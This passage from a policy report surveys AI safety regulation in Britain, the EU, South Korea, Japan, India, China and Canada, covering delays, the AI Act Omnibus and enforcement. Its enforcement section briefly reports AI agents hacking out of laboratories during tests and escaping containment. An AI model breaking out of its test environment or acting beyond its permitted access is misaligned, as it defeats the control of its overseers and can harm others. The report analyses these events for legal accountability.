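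It also argues that elected ministers, accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. At present a company decides this for itself whenever it releases a model, and the institute can only advise.

The committee cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. It argues that safety rules would help growth because people and businesses will not adopt AI widely if they do not trust it. I expect that to be true in hospitals and government departments, where failures can do serious harm, but many people already use AI tools that they don't fully trust.

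The committee recommends both British legislation and an international agreement. Its proposals include targeted laws, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm and a convention on AI safety, and it is already taking evidence on how Britain could secure a convention in 2027.

### Powers in the cyber bill

The government has meanwhile moved some way towards regulating developers, through a bill that it wrote for another purpose. On 12 October the Cabinet Office announced that it would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with AI risks, including loss of control, and to cover the reporting of near misses. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said. A week later the government tabled an amendment.

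According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the clause was meant to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Smith reads it much more broadly, as letting ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms, require them to test their models and impose sanctions on those that refused. A developer could fall under the law as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith objected that the government had added the clause so late that Parliament would have only one real chance to examine it, on 26 October.

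Both descriptions could be accurate, because the clause would let ministers make detailed rules later, after consulting industry, but would require nothing of developers until they did. Parliament has recently given ministers a similar power. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets them make regulations on AI safety, particularly about illegal AI-generated content, but by mid-October they had made none.

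In August the government had proposed another power in the same bill. On national security grounds, a minister could order companies in critical sectors to stop using a supplier, without naming the supplier in public (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The power is not specific to AI, but a minister could use it to remove a dangerous model from the electricity grid or the health service. The developer could still sell the model to everyone else.

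The bill was not yet law on 30 November, when Burnham's office announced that the government would table one more amendment, about public services.

The AI clause weakens the government's case for waiting. If Britain can claim powers over developers anywhere in the world to protect its power stations, where developers are based cannot fully justify having no frontier AI law.

### Explanation or excuse?

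The wish to seek international agreement first cannot explain the first two years of delay. Labour's manifesto did not make regulation depend on other countries, and the reasons reported in 2025 were American policy and copyright. By October 2026 Narayan was arguing that a bill was unnecessary, and by late November Burnham was arguing that countries had to act together. Because the government's reasons kept changing while its decision stayed the same, they probably do not explain the decision. The change of prime minister accounts for some of the change in reasons, but Burnham inherited the same majority and manifesto.

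Britain's behaviour abroad is also odd for a government that puts international agreement first. In September 2026 it did not back the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, although the Call was for governments to coordinate standards and share incident reports. Ministers may have preferred the G20, reasonably, because the United States and China belong to it, host most of the leading developers, and had not joined the Call. But the G20 works by consensus and Trump opposes robust regulation, so if Britain legislates only after the G20 agrees, it gives the United States a say over whether Parliament acts.

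It makes sense to wait for international agreement on common thresholds and limits on training, because a British limit would not bind laboratories in California or Hangzhou. But Britain could require incident reports from companies that sell models there, and better protect those companies' British staff, without any other country's consent. Waiting for international agreement on these measures looks like an excuse.

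Company influence may help explain the delay, but the evidence for it is thin. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. Onwurah called this a clear conflict of interest. Clifford's two roles show how close the government is to one developer, but not that Anthropic wanted the bill delayed.

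The coming year should make the government's intentions clearer. Ministers who mean to carry out an agreement would publish a draft bill before the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, so that Parliament could act soon afterwards. They would use the cyber bill's powers once they had them, and set a date after which Britain would legislate even without a deal. If instead they cite the talks whenever someone asks about a bill, and the consultation on the cyber rules produces none, that would fit the pattern of signing agreements as a substitute for action.

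The government also has little time to pass a law before the next general election, which is due by August 2029. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, doubts that Burnham will keep to his timetable, given his first four months in office. Even if he does, a bill that waited for the summit would probably not become law before 2028, five years after Bletchley.

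## Why did the European Union postpone part of its AI Act?

Britain has put off its AI law until other countries agree on one, but the European Union has already legislated. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the Bletchley summit, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. The EU's implementation gap therefore consists of delayed deadlines, missing technical detail and limited enforcement.

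In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's rules on "high-risk" uses of AI by 12 to 16 months. The standards and regulators those rules depend on were not ready, and industry and several governments wanted relief. The EU did not postpone the rules on frontier models, which are the ones that match the summit texts.

### Two sets of rules in one act

Whether the high-risk rules apply depends on what a system does. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives the examples of software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a surgical robot, can also be high-risk. The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check its data for bias, keep records and let people oversee it. National authorities enforce most of these rules.

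The other set of rules covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the Act's term for models that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers of the most advanced ones, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's and New York's laws. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises all GPAI developers directly, whereas under the GDPR the regulator in a company's host country takes the lead.

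| Promise | High-risk systems | GPAI models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed risk thresholds | None: the Act lists uses and products | Partly: a computing threshold triggers the duties, but developers decide how much risk is acceptable |
| Outside testing | Partly: outside bodies assess some products and biometric tools, and most other makers assess themselves | Partly: developers must test, and the AI Office can demand access and run its own tests |
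| Incident reporting | Yes, to national authorities | Yes, to the AI Office |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for people who report breaches of the Act | Yes, with a confidential channel to the AI Office |

The EU has gone further on whistleblowers than it promised. The September Call does not mention them, and the EU is not listed as a signatory to the Paris Declaration. It has done less than it promised on thresholds, because it endorsed the Seoul plan and then largely let companies set the limits.

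### What changed in July 2026

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, in November 2025. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the national governments, did so on 29 June, according to a footnote in the Omnibus itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a summary that its research service updated in October 2026, wrongly gives the adoption date as 29 May. Parliament's vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release, *AI Act* (2026). The Omnibus took effect on 27 July, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start.

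| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent | None | 2 December 2026 |
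| Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI models | August 2026 | Unchanged |

The Omnibus also weakened some duties. Employers previously had to ensure that staff who use AI understood it sufficiently, but now they need only take measures to support that understanding. Legislators also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, although the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate machinery law by August 2028.

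The delay will have lasting effects because the Act already exempted systems that reach the market before the high-risk rules start, as long as their makers don't significantly change the design. A company that launches a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling the same version for years without meeting those rules. Under the original timetable, it would have had to launch by August 2026 to be exempt.

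### Late standards and missing regulators

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not specify how a company should measure it. A harmonised standard, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, would describe the tests and records a company needs. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, meaning regulators assume it complies unless they can show otherwise. Without a standard, a company that makes a hiring tool has to devise its own method without knowing whether authorities in 27 countries will accept it.

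The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for these documents in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was final, so their committees started work while legislators were still changing the rules. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the European Parliament's research service reports that the rest are still in development. The Commission could have written its own specifications instead, but the Omnibus's preamble lists both those and the official guidance as late.

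Many governments were late too. Member states had to tell the Commission by August 2025 which office would be their single contact point for enforcement, but only eight had done so by March 2026, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Naming a contact point takes very little capacity, so the delay is hard to explain by limited capacity, as Chayes and Chayes would. The governments that had missed the deadline also sat in the Council, which then granted the extra time.

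These delays are a good reason for postponing the rules on hiring and credit, which were days from taking effect, but a weaker reason for the rest of the package. The rules for products weren't due to take effect for another year, and a duty to train staff doesn't need a European standard. The Commission had proposed starting the high-risk rules earlier if it found the standards ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. Parliament and the Council adopted the latest dates for everyone, which gave companies certainty but removed any chance of an earlier start.

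### Who asked for the delay, and what they got

TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook* reports that 40 large businesses signed a "Stop the Clock" petition in the summer of 2025, asking for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The EU postponed the rules for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for products by 12 months, but did not delay the rules for GPAI models.

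Sweden's prime minister had called for a pause in June 2025, and that November France and Germany backed a one-year delay for high-risk systems. The Omnibus is also part of a broader effort to simplify EU legislation, which EU leaders had requested. The Commission has proposed ten such packages since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Competitiveness was therefore a motive before anyone knew how late the standards would be.

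Machinery makers gained the most, because the final text took machinery out of the Act's direct scope. Negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but disagreements over AI in regulated products delayed it until May, according to Mondaq (2026). Parliament could claim the new ban on "nudification" apps as a success. The ban followed a scandal over sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

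American pressure explains the Omnibus less well. The Trump administration criticised the code of practice that accompanies the GPAI rules (Bertuzzi, 2025, *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*). But the strictest GPAI duties fall mainly on American developers, and the EU left those duties unchanged. It eased the high-risk rules instead, which bind many European banks, employers and manufacturers. Fear of Washington may matter more for the EU's next decisions. In September 2026 the New York Times found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly, given the economic and geopolitical downsides of acting alone, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

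### Deregulation or borrowed time?

Before the Commission published its digital package, which also covered privacy law, more than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions called it a historic rollback of digital rights. But Parliament said in its press release that the changes help companies comply while keeping the Act's main provisions.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the problem is that the EU kept those provisions. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Raposo argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus's changes are "more cosmetic than real". On this view, the postponement gives Brussels more time, but companies will face the same burden later.

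Raposo is right about most of the text, since the main high-risk requirements survive, but the civil-society groups are closer to the truth about the effects. Job applicants and borrowers must wait 16 months longer for protection, and tools that reach the market in the meantime may never have to comply. The new ban, however, makes the law stricter, since the original Act had no such prohibition. Whether the postponement turns into deregulation depends mostly on the standards bodies, which had 14 months left when the first standard came out. If they also miss the December 2027 deadline, the argument for the first delay will apply again.

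### The Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose AI had no harmonised standards either, and the Commission has not yet asked for any. Their rules could start on time because the Commission used a quicker substitute, a Code of Practice that thirteen independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The Commission also had far fewer companies to deal with and did not need 27 national authorities to be ready.

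Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Signatories can show compliance by following the Code. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance some other way and, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), lose the legal certainty that signatories get. Even signatories do not get the presumption of conformity, which only a harmonised standard provides.

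*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission, lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. An earlier version listed 28, but the names since removed were small organisations. xAI signed only the safety chapter. No leading Chinese developer is on the list. Meta refused to sign, and its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said the Code went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews (2025).

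The safety chapter turns the Act's general duties into specific ones:

- **Thresholds.** A developer defines measurable levels of risk for each kind of systemic danger, says which it will accept, and gives the AI Office its full safety framework.
- **Testing.** Independent outside evaluators must test the model as well as the developer's own staff. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.
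- **Incidents.** The developer must send a first report within 2 days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm.
- **Whistleblowers.** The developer must not retaliate against workers who tell the authorities about systemic risks.

The Code is much firmer on outside testing than the Paris Declaration or the laws of California and New York. Its thresholds have the same weakness as those in the state laws, because the company still chooses the limit. Unlike those laws, however, the Code lets a regulator see the full framework and object to it.

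### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million per violation. Models on the market before August 2025 have another year to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

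The AI Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered protection against theft, access for outside evaluators and monitoring after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. A company that ignores a request can get a second request and then a fine.

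The Hugging Face hack is the first hard case. OpenAI notified the EU under the Act, according to Euractiv, but Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. Both accounts can be true if the notice came after the post. In October the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. It had found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. In November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed. By early December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, Bloomberg reported. A spokesperson, however, said the Commission was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently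 assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Axel Voss, a German conservative member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), The Future Society and other groups have asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check what developers say about their computing power and test results, because the strictest duties depend on companies' own declarations.

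More staff would not settle the legal dispute. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and the incidents happened during tests. The Commission's best argument is probably Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use. If that covers a laboratory's own tests, letting an agent escape could be a failure of risk assessment. OpenAI could also argue that the hack happened in July, before the Commission's powers began, although the duties had applied for nearly a year. If the companies win on the exemption, a company whose model hacks its way out of a European laboratory before release may not have breached any duty under the Act, however much damage the model does.

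## What have Asian governments and other AI middle powers put into law?

The EU's AI Office can demand documents from developers of frontier models and fine them. Few of the other governments that signed a summit text have these powers, and most host no company that builds such models. Researchers call the more influential countries in this position AI middle powers, such as South Korea, Japan, India, Brazil and Canada. They cannot control how a developer trains a model, but they have some say over how companies sell and use it through their markets and regulators. China has frontier developers, so it is not a middle power, but its binding AI rules are a useful comparison.

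### Twenty jurisdictions, clause by clause

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the European Union with nineteen other jurisdictions, including France, Germany and the United Kingdom. In June and July 2026, five researchers read statutes, decrees, ministry guidance, national strategies and unpassed bills. They kept 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or that contained clauses about dangers specific to general-purpose AI.

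They looked for clauses on four subjects: assessing large-scale risks, testing models, prohibiting dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. For each clause they recorded who has to act, how firm the wording is, and whether the document is binding law. This produced 382 records. They made another 205 records for cases where a completed search found no rule, which distinguishes countries without a rule from countries nobody has checked.

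Fifteen of the twenty jurisdictions have clauses on at least three of the four subjects. The count in the paper's abstract is sixteen, which seems to include Germany, since Germany reaches three only if EU law is counted. But just 85 of the 382 clauses (22 percent) are in binding law. The EU has 26 of these and Brazil has 18, while about half of the jurisdictions have no binding clauses of their own.

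Schwab and colleagues conclude that the jurisdictions "converge on form, but diverge on force". Three governments could each publish a text about testing large models before release, and they would look identical on a chart of subjects covered. But one text might be a statute with fines, another a set of conditions for companies that want government contracts, and the third a paragraph in a national strategy.

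The difference is greatest for testing. The researchers found 136 clauses on it, of which six are in binding law. Ninety let the party under test assess itself and thirty allow an independent assessor; some allow both. Most clauses name a kind of test without defining failure. According to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding testing duty on a model developer, though a later section counts Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as one. The abstract is closer to the truth, because under Article 30 providers of certain sensitive systems only have to make an effort to get them certified.

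Clauses on incident reporting are even rarer. The study found 27, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty of their own. Only three clauses set both a deadline and a consequence for missing it. Two are in EU law, and the third covers Brazilian courts' use of generative AI. Outside the EU, no developer in the sample has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

Five governments in the sample, Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, later backed the September Call, which asks for stronger incident reporting. The researchers finished collecting data on 30 July, so their results give a baseline for judging those governments later. At that point, Canada and South Africa had no reporting rule, Kenya had promised a reporting channel that did not yet exist, and Singapore had recommended reporting above a threshold it had not set.

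The record is weakest on risk thresholds. None of the 127 prohibitions the study found defines a capability level at which it takes effect.

These results describe texts, not what regulators and companies do. The jurisdictions were chosen to cover a range of regions and sizes, so the percentages do not apply to the rest of the world. The study's categories come partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU has the most complete record. Each section of a document counts as one record, so a long voluntary code adds far more to the total than a short, strict statute. The 22 percent is therefore good evidence that most of the text is not binding, but a poor measure of how much regulation a company faces. The study leaves out defence and national security, and does not count duties to report near misses.

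Claude Opus, a language model, proposed the coding for about 80 percent of the records, and a researcher checked each proposal against the original. The pattern held when the main analysis was repeated without twelve documents that qualified only because they defined generative AI by its output. The remaining documents focused more on models themselves.

A wider survey that used different methods reached a similar conclusion. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) found that 128 of 135 governments had made some commitment to responsible AI, but the average score was only about 35 out of 100. The index covers many subjects besides safety, such as gender equality, workers' rights and government purchasing. Government policy counts for 60 percent of the score, broader conditions such as the rule of law for 30 percent, and the work of civil-society groups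 for 10 percent. A government loses points if there is credible evidence that it uses AI in unacceptable ways, such as mass surveillance. The researchers found such evidence in 35 countries, including South Korea, Japan, India, China and Canada.

Where a government had a policy on one of the index's subjects, the researchers found evidence that it had acted on the policy in 55 percent of cases (45 percent in developing countries). Those figures are generous because the most common evidence was training courses and workshops, which 70 countries had held, while only 28 had an independent oversight body. The data end in September 2025, before South Korea's law took effect.

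### South Korea's law and its grace period

South Korea co-hosted the May 2024 summit where ministers set out plans to agree on common risk thresholds. Seven months later, its National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act almost unanimously, and the act took effect on 22 January 2026. Officials called its safety duties for frontier AI a world first (Jie, 2026, *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*). The act may be the first national law of its kind, but frontier AI duties had already applied in the EU since August 2025 and in California since 1 January 2026.

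South Korea's act covers "high-impact" uses such as medical devices and hiring, labels for AI-generated content, and the safety of "high-performance" models. A single system can fall under more than one set of duties. To count as high-performance, a model must have used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, use state-of-the-art technology and pose a severe risk. The EU's threshold is 10²⁵ calculations, so a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ would face the strictest EU duties for models but not the Korean duties for high-performance models.

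A developer above South Korea's threshold must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks, set up a system to monitor safety incidents, and send the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. According to Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, large foreign companies must also name a representative in South Korea, so the ministry has somebody to contact. Schwab and colleagues found that no other jurisdiction in the sample had legislated such duties on its own rather than through EU membership.

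The penalties are very small. AlgeriaTech, a news site, puts the maximum fine at 30 million won, roughly $20,000. It applies to companies that fail to name a representative or give required notices, refuse inspections, or ignore corrective orders. Failing to assess a model's risks is not on that list, so the ministry would first have to order a developer to do the assessment and could fine it only for refusing.

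The ministry has announced a grace period of at least a year, until 22 January 2027, during which it will not impose even these fines. According to the US International Trade Administration, it will also generally put off investigations during that time, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life. This probably matters more than the delay to the fines, because a regulator that does not investigate will seldom learn that a developer has skipped a risk assessment. In October, 심 (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례* that Amazon Web Services, which sells AI services in South Korea, had praised the country's preference for guidance over punishment as an example for other countries.

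The act does not create a channel for reporting incidents to the government. The only Korean reporting rule that Schwab and colleagues found is in voluntary guidelines for banks and other financial companies. In the summer of 2026, the ministry was consulting on a notice that might partly fill this gap for developers of high-performance models.

Members of the National Assembly proposed nine amendments to the law between 22 June and 3 August, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026), and the proposals differ in direction. A bill from the conservative opposition would let the state designate and manage models that threaten national security or public safety. One from the governing party would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Others would relax the labelling rules. A study group on reforming the act began drafting clauses in September,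 ZDNet Korea reported. An amendment that took effect in July does more for the industry's sales than for safety because, according to Edaily, it tells public bodies to give priority to AI products when they buy.

South Korea was one of Andrew Walter's cases of mock compliance with banking standards. Its AI grace period differs in one respect: the ministry announced it openly and set a minimum length. The comparison will be fairer if the ministry extends the grace period in January 2027, or ends it and still investigates nobody.

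### Guidance in Japan

In 2023, Japan led the Hiroshima Process, through which the G7 agreed on principles and a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi cited that work at the United Nations in September 2026 and said Japan intended to host an AI summit, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026).

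Japan's parliament passed an AI promotion act in May 2025. The act set up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister, required a national plan for AI, and asked companies to cooperate with government policy. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give companies advice, but it cannot fine them under the act. Schwab and colleagues found 25 relevant clauses in Japanese documents, none in binding law.

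That count probably understates how much pressure Japanese companies feel. Schwab and colleagues interviewed an expert who said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". As an example, the expert said the government had excluded certain telecoms suppliers on security grounds through guidance that did not name them. A company that depends on a ministry for contracts or licences has good reason to comply.

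The clearest AI example is Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI, which ministries updated in June 2026. Suppliers must complete check sheets about their testing. A system must pass verification before release and again after a major update to its model. Public bodies and their suppliers must also report incidents. But a developer that does not sell to the Japanese government can ignore the guideline. It's also unclear whether an American company with little need for a Japanese ministry's goodwill would treat other guidance as binding.

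Japan's AI safety institute tests frontier models by agreement with developers, much like its British counterpart. Japan has no common risk thresholds. Its general whistleblower law protects people who report conduct that is punishable under other laws, and a 2025 amendment added criminal penalties for retaliation. Japan's AI act contains no penalties, so an engineer who reported careless safety tests would need to show that the company had broken some other law to be protected.

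### India's decision not to legislate

In November 2025, three months before it hosted the AI Impact Summit, India published governance guidelines that relied on existing laws instead of a new AI act. The guidelines say a human should approve critical actions by autonomous systems. Schwab and colleagues found nine relevant Indian documents, only one of which was binding.

That document, a February 2026 amendment to the rules for online platforms, deals with AI-generated content. It gives platforms less time to take down unlawful material. A platform that breaks the rules can lose its safe harbour, the legal protection against liability for what its users post. The amendment imposes no duties on the companies that build AI models.

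India's fastest reporting rule also comes from older law. Organisations must report cyber incidents within six hours to CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, which now lists attacks that use AI among the events to report. If an AI agent broke into an Indian hospital's network, the hospital would have to report it. The rule would not require a report if a model gave someone accurate instructions for making a toxin, because that involves no break-in.

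The Indian guidelines also propose a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report without fear of punishment. The database does not exist yet. A committee of India's central bank similarly recommended a "tolerant, good-faith approach" to reports from banks. Schwab and colleagues found no other country that had deliberately left out penalties. People report mistakes more readily when they don't expect punishment, but without penalties a company with something serious to hide can simply stay silent.

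India has been more consistent than many signatories. It joined neither of the autumn 2026 texts, and its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" at the United Nations in September. Its main unfulfilled promise is the Seoul plan for common thresholds.

### What are China's rules for?

China endorsed the summit texts from Bletchley and Paris but not the Seoul plan or the texts of autumn 2026, so it has committed to almost nothing on the four promises. It also has no general AI law. The State Council, China's cabinet, put one on its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but left it out of the 2025 plan. However, several binding rules apply to Chinese AI companies.

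The most important are the interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion, it has to carry out a security assessment and register the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A technical standard describes the test:

1. The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, from subversion and discrimination to breaches of privacy.
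2. It draws at least 1,000 questions at random and puts them to the model.
3. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable, so a model that fails 101 questions out of 1,000 does not pass.

Here a public body has set a pass mark for release, which the Seoul ministers did not manage to do. But the risks the standard covers are mostly about what a chatbot says, and the first group listed is content that violates "core socialist values". It does not test whether a model can help make a pathogen or whether a model resists being shut down. The measures also exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China, so they do not cover a dangerous model that a laboratory uses only internally.

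Since September 2025, Chinese services have had to put visible labels and hidden markers on AI-generated content. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report serious cyber incidents within one hour, and most other network operators within four hours. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added its first mention of AI. It provides for state support for research and better monitoring of risks, but sets no specific duties for developers. The same law lets anyone report threats to network security and requires officials to keep the informant's identity confidential.

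These rules mostly serve aims other than the summit promises. The best evidence is their timing. China adopted its generative AI measures in July 2023, more than three months before Bletchley, and built them on earlier rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The test questions show that controlling public opinion was a central aim, although fraud and privacy matter too. China does take the dangers named at Bletchley seriously in some official texts. A safety framework that a standards body updated in September 2025 discusses loss of control and weapons, but companies do not have to follow it.

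The registration system could still become useful for safety, because a regulator that already decides whether a chatbot may launch could add questions about pathogens or hacking to its test without waiting for a new law. In Britain, ministers would first have to give a regulator the power to require a test.

### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's government introduced an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, and later proposed to extend it to general-purpose systems. The bill was still in committee when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, so it lapsed, and the government has not revived it.

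In its 2026 strategy, "AI for All", the Canadian government promised to expand the national testing institute. An expert whom Schwab and colleagues interviewed did not expect Canada to adopt a general AI law, because the government puts commercial growth first. The same expert said a voluntary code for developers carried little weight because the main frontier companies had not signed it. So Canada, which signed the Paris summit statement, the September Call and the Paris Declaration, has one of the clearest adoption gaps.

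| Country | Agreed risk thresholds | Outside testing | Incident reporting | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A computing threshold decides who is covered; no common limit on risk | Developers assess their own models and report to the ministry | None in the AI act; voluntary for financial firms | General law only |
| Japan | None | The institute tests by consent; suppliers to government face checks | Public bodies and their suppliers only | General law only |
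| India | None | Recommended, not required | Cyber incidents, within six hours | Internal channels at some companies |
| China | A pass mark for content, not for catastrophic risk | The company or a hired assessor tests before a public launch | Serious cyber incidents, mostly within one to four hours | Confidentiality for people who report cyber threats |
| Canada | None | The institute tests by consent | None | General law only |

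### Why so little of it binds developers

Governments in Asia have often put industrial growth and safety in the same law and under the same ministry. Chung (2026), a lawyer at a Korean patent firm, describes South Korea's AI Basic Act as a "dual-track" law that combines promotion and oversight. That probably made it easier to pass, because legislators who wanted subsidies and those who wanted safeguards could vote for the same bill. But the two aims can conflict, and the science ministry, which is responsible for both, has said it would rather boost industry than punish companies, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). In Japan, the growth aim is in the law's title.

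Dependence on foreign models also makes governments cautious, because strict rules might delay new releases, a worry Britain shares. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* warns that this reliance could gradually narrow the choices of Europe, Japan and South Korea in areas from defence to culture. Many governments have responded by trying to develop their own AI, which Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends as "sovereign AI". Governments seeking investors for a national model have another reason to avoid strict rules. But dependence is a poor explanation for the lack of whistleblower laws, since developers are unlikely to leave a market because their employees there can report dangers safely.

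Most governments have also given responsibility for AI to regulators they created for other purposes. Schwab and colleagues counted 144 public bodies with some role in governing general-purpose AI, and only 31 of them were set up for AI. Four of those 31 have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner, a post so far only proposed in a bill.

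Older regulators can act quickly because they already have power over the companies they supervise. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued guidance on AI in February 2026 that is not legally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Across the sample, financial regulators in four countries issued more than a quarter of the non-binding clauses backed by an enforcement power. However, a bank supervisor has authority only over banks, and its reporting rules cover events such as outages, data breaches and suspicious payments, while an AI model can cause great harm without any of these.

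The strictest proposals in the sample come from countries with small AI industries. Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted bills with mandatory duties for developers, while richer countries with more AI companies prefer voluntary measures. One might expect this from Putnam's account, because a country with few AI companies has few opponents to a strict law. But none of the four bills has passed, and a draft bill, like a declaration, carries little political risk for a government until somebody has to vote on it. Chile's bill has been in the legislature since 2024, and two experts told the researchers they did not expect it to advance in its present form. Academics, companies and civil-society groups had criticised it, and the government that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. In September, Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the United Nations, "We refuse to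 surrender our technological future to paranoia."

South Africa does not yet have an AI bill. It withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026, five months before it backed the September Call.

### Can middle powers bind frontier developers?

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, believes that middle powers are wasting their effort when they try to regulate how AI models are developed. His paper *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* starts from the Brussels Effect. Developers cannot practically build a separate model for each market, so a strict condition for entering a large one is in effect a rule about how they develop their models. Europe could impose such conditions in data protection because few politicians were paying attention, which gave officials time to build routines that companies got used to before opposition formed.

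Leicht thinks that time has passed. Governments now see AI as central to their economies and security, and Washington watches closely who regulates its companies. Whenever a rule becomes expensive, a developer can ask the American government for help, and the middle power will back down. Treaties would do no better, because no American government would let other countries decide what it does on AI. Leicht adds that trying does harm, because it lets American opponents of regulation describe safety as a foreign project and makes safety campaigners in middle powers seem indifferent to their own countries' interests.

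Leicht wants middle powers to prepare for AI that others build, by strengthening defences against misuse and protecting their economies. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that countries without frontier models would by default take on the risks of AI and get few of the benefits. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

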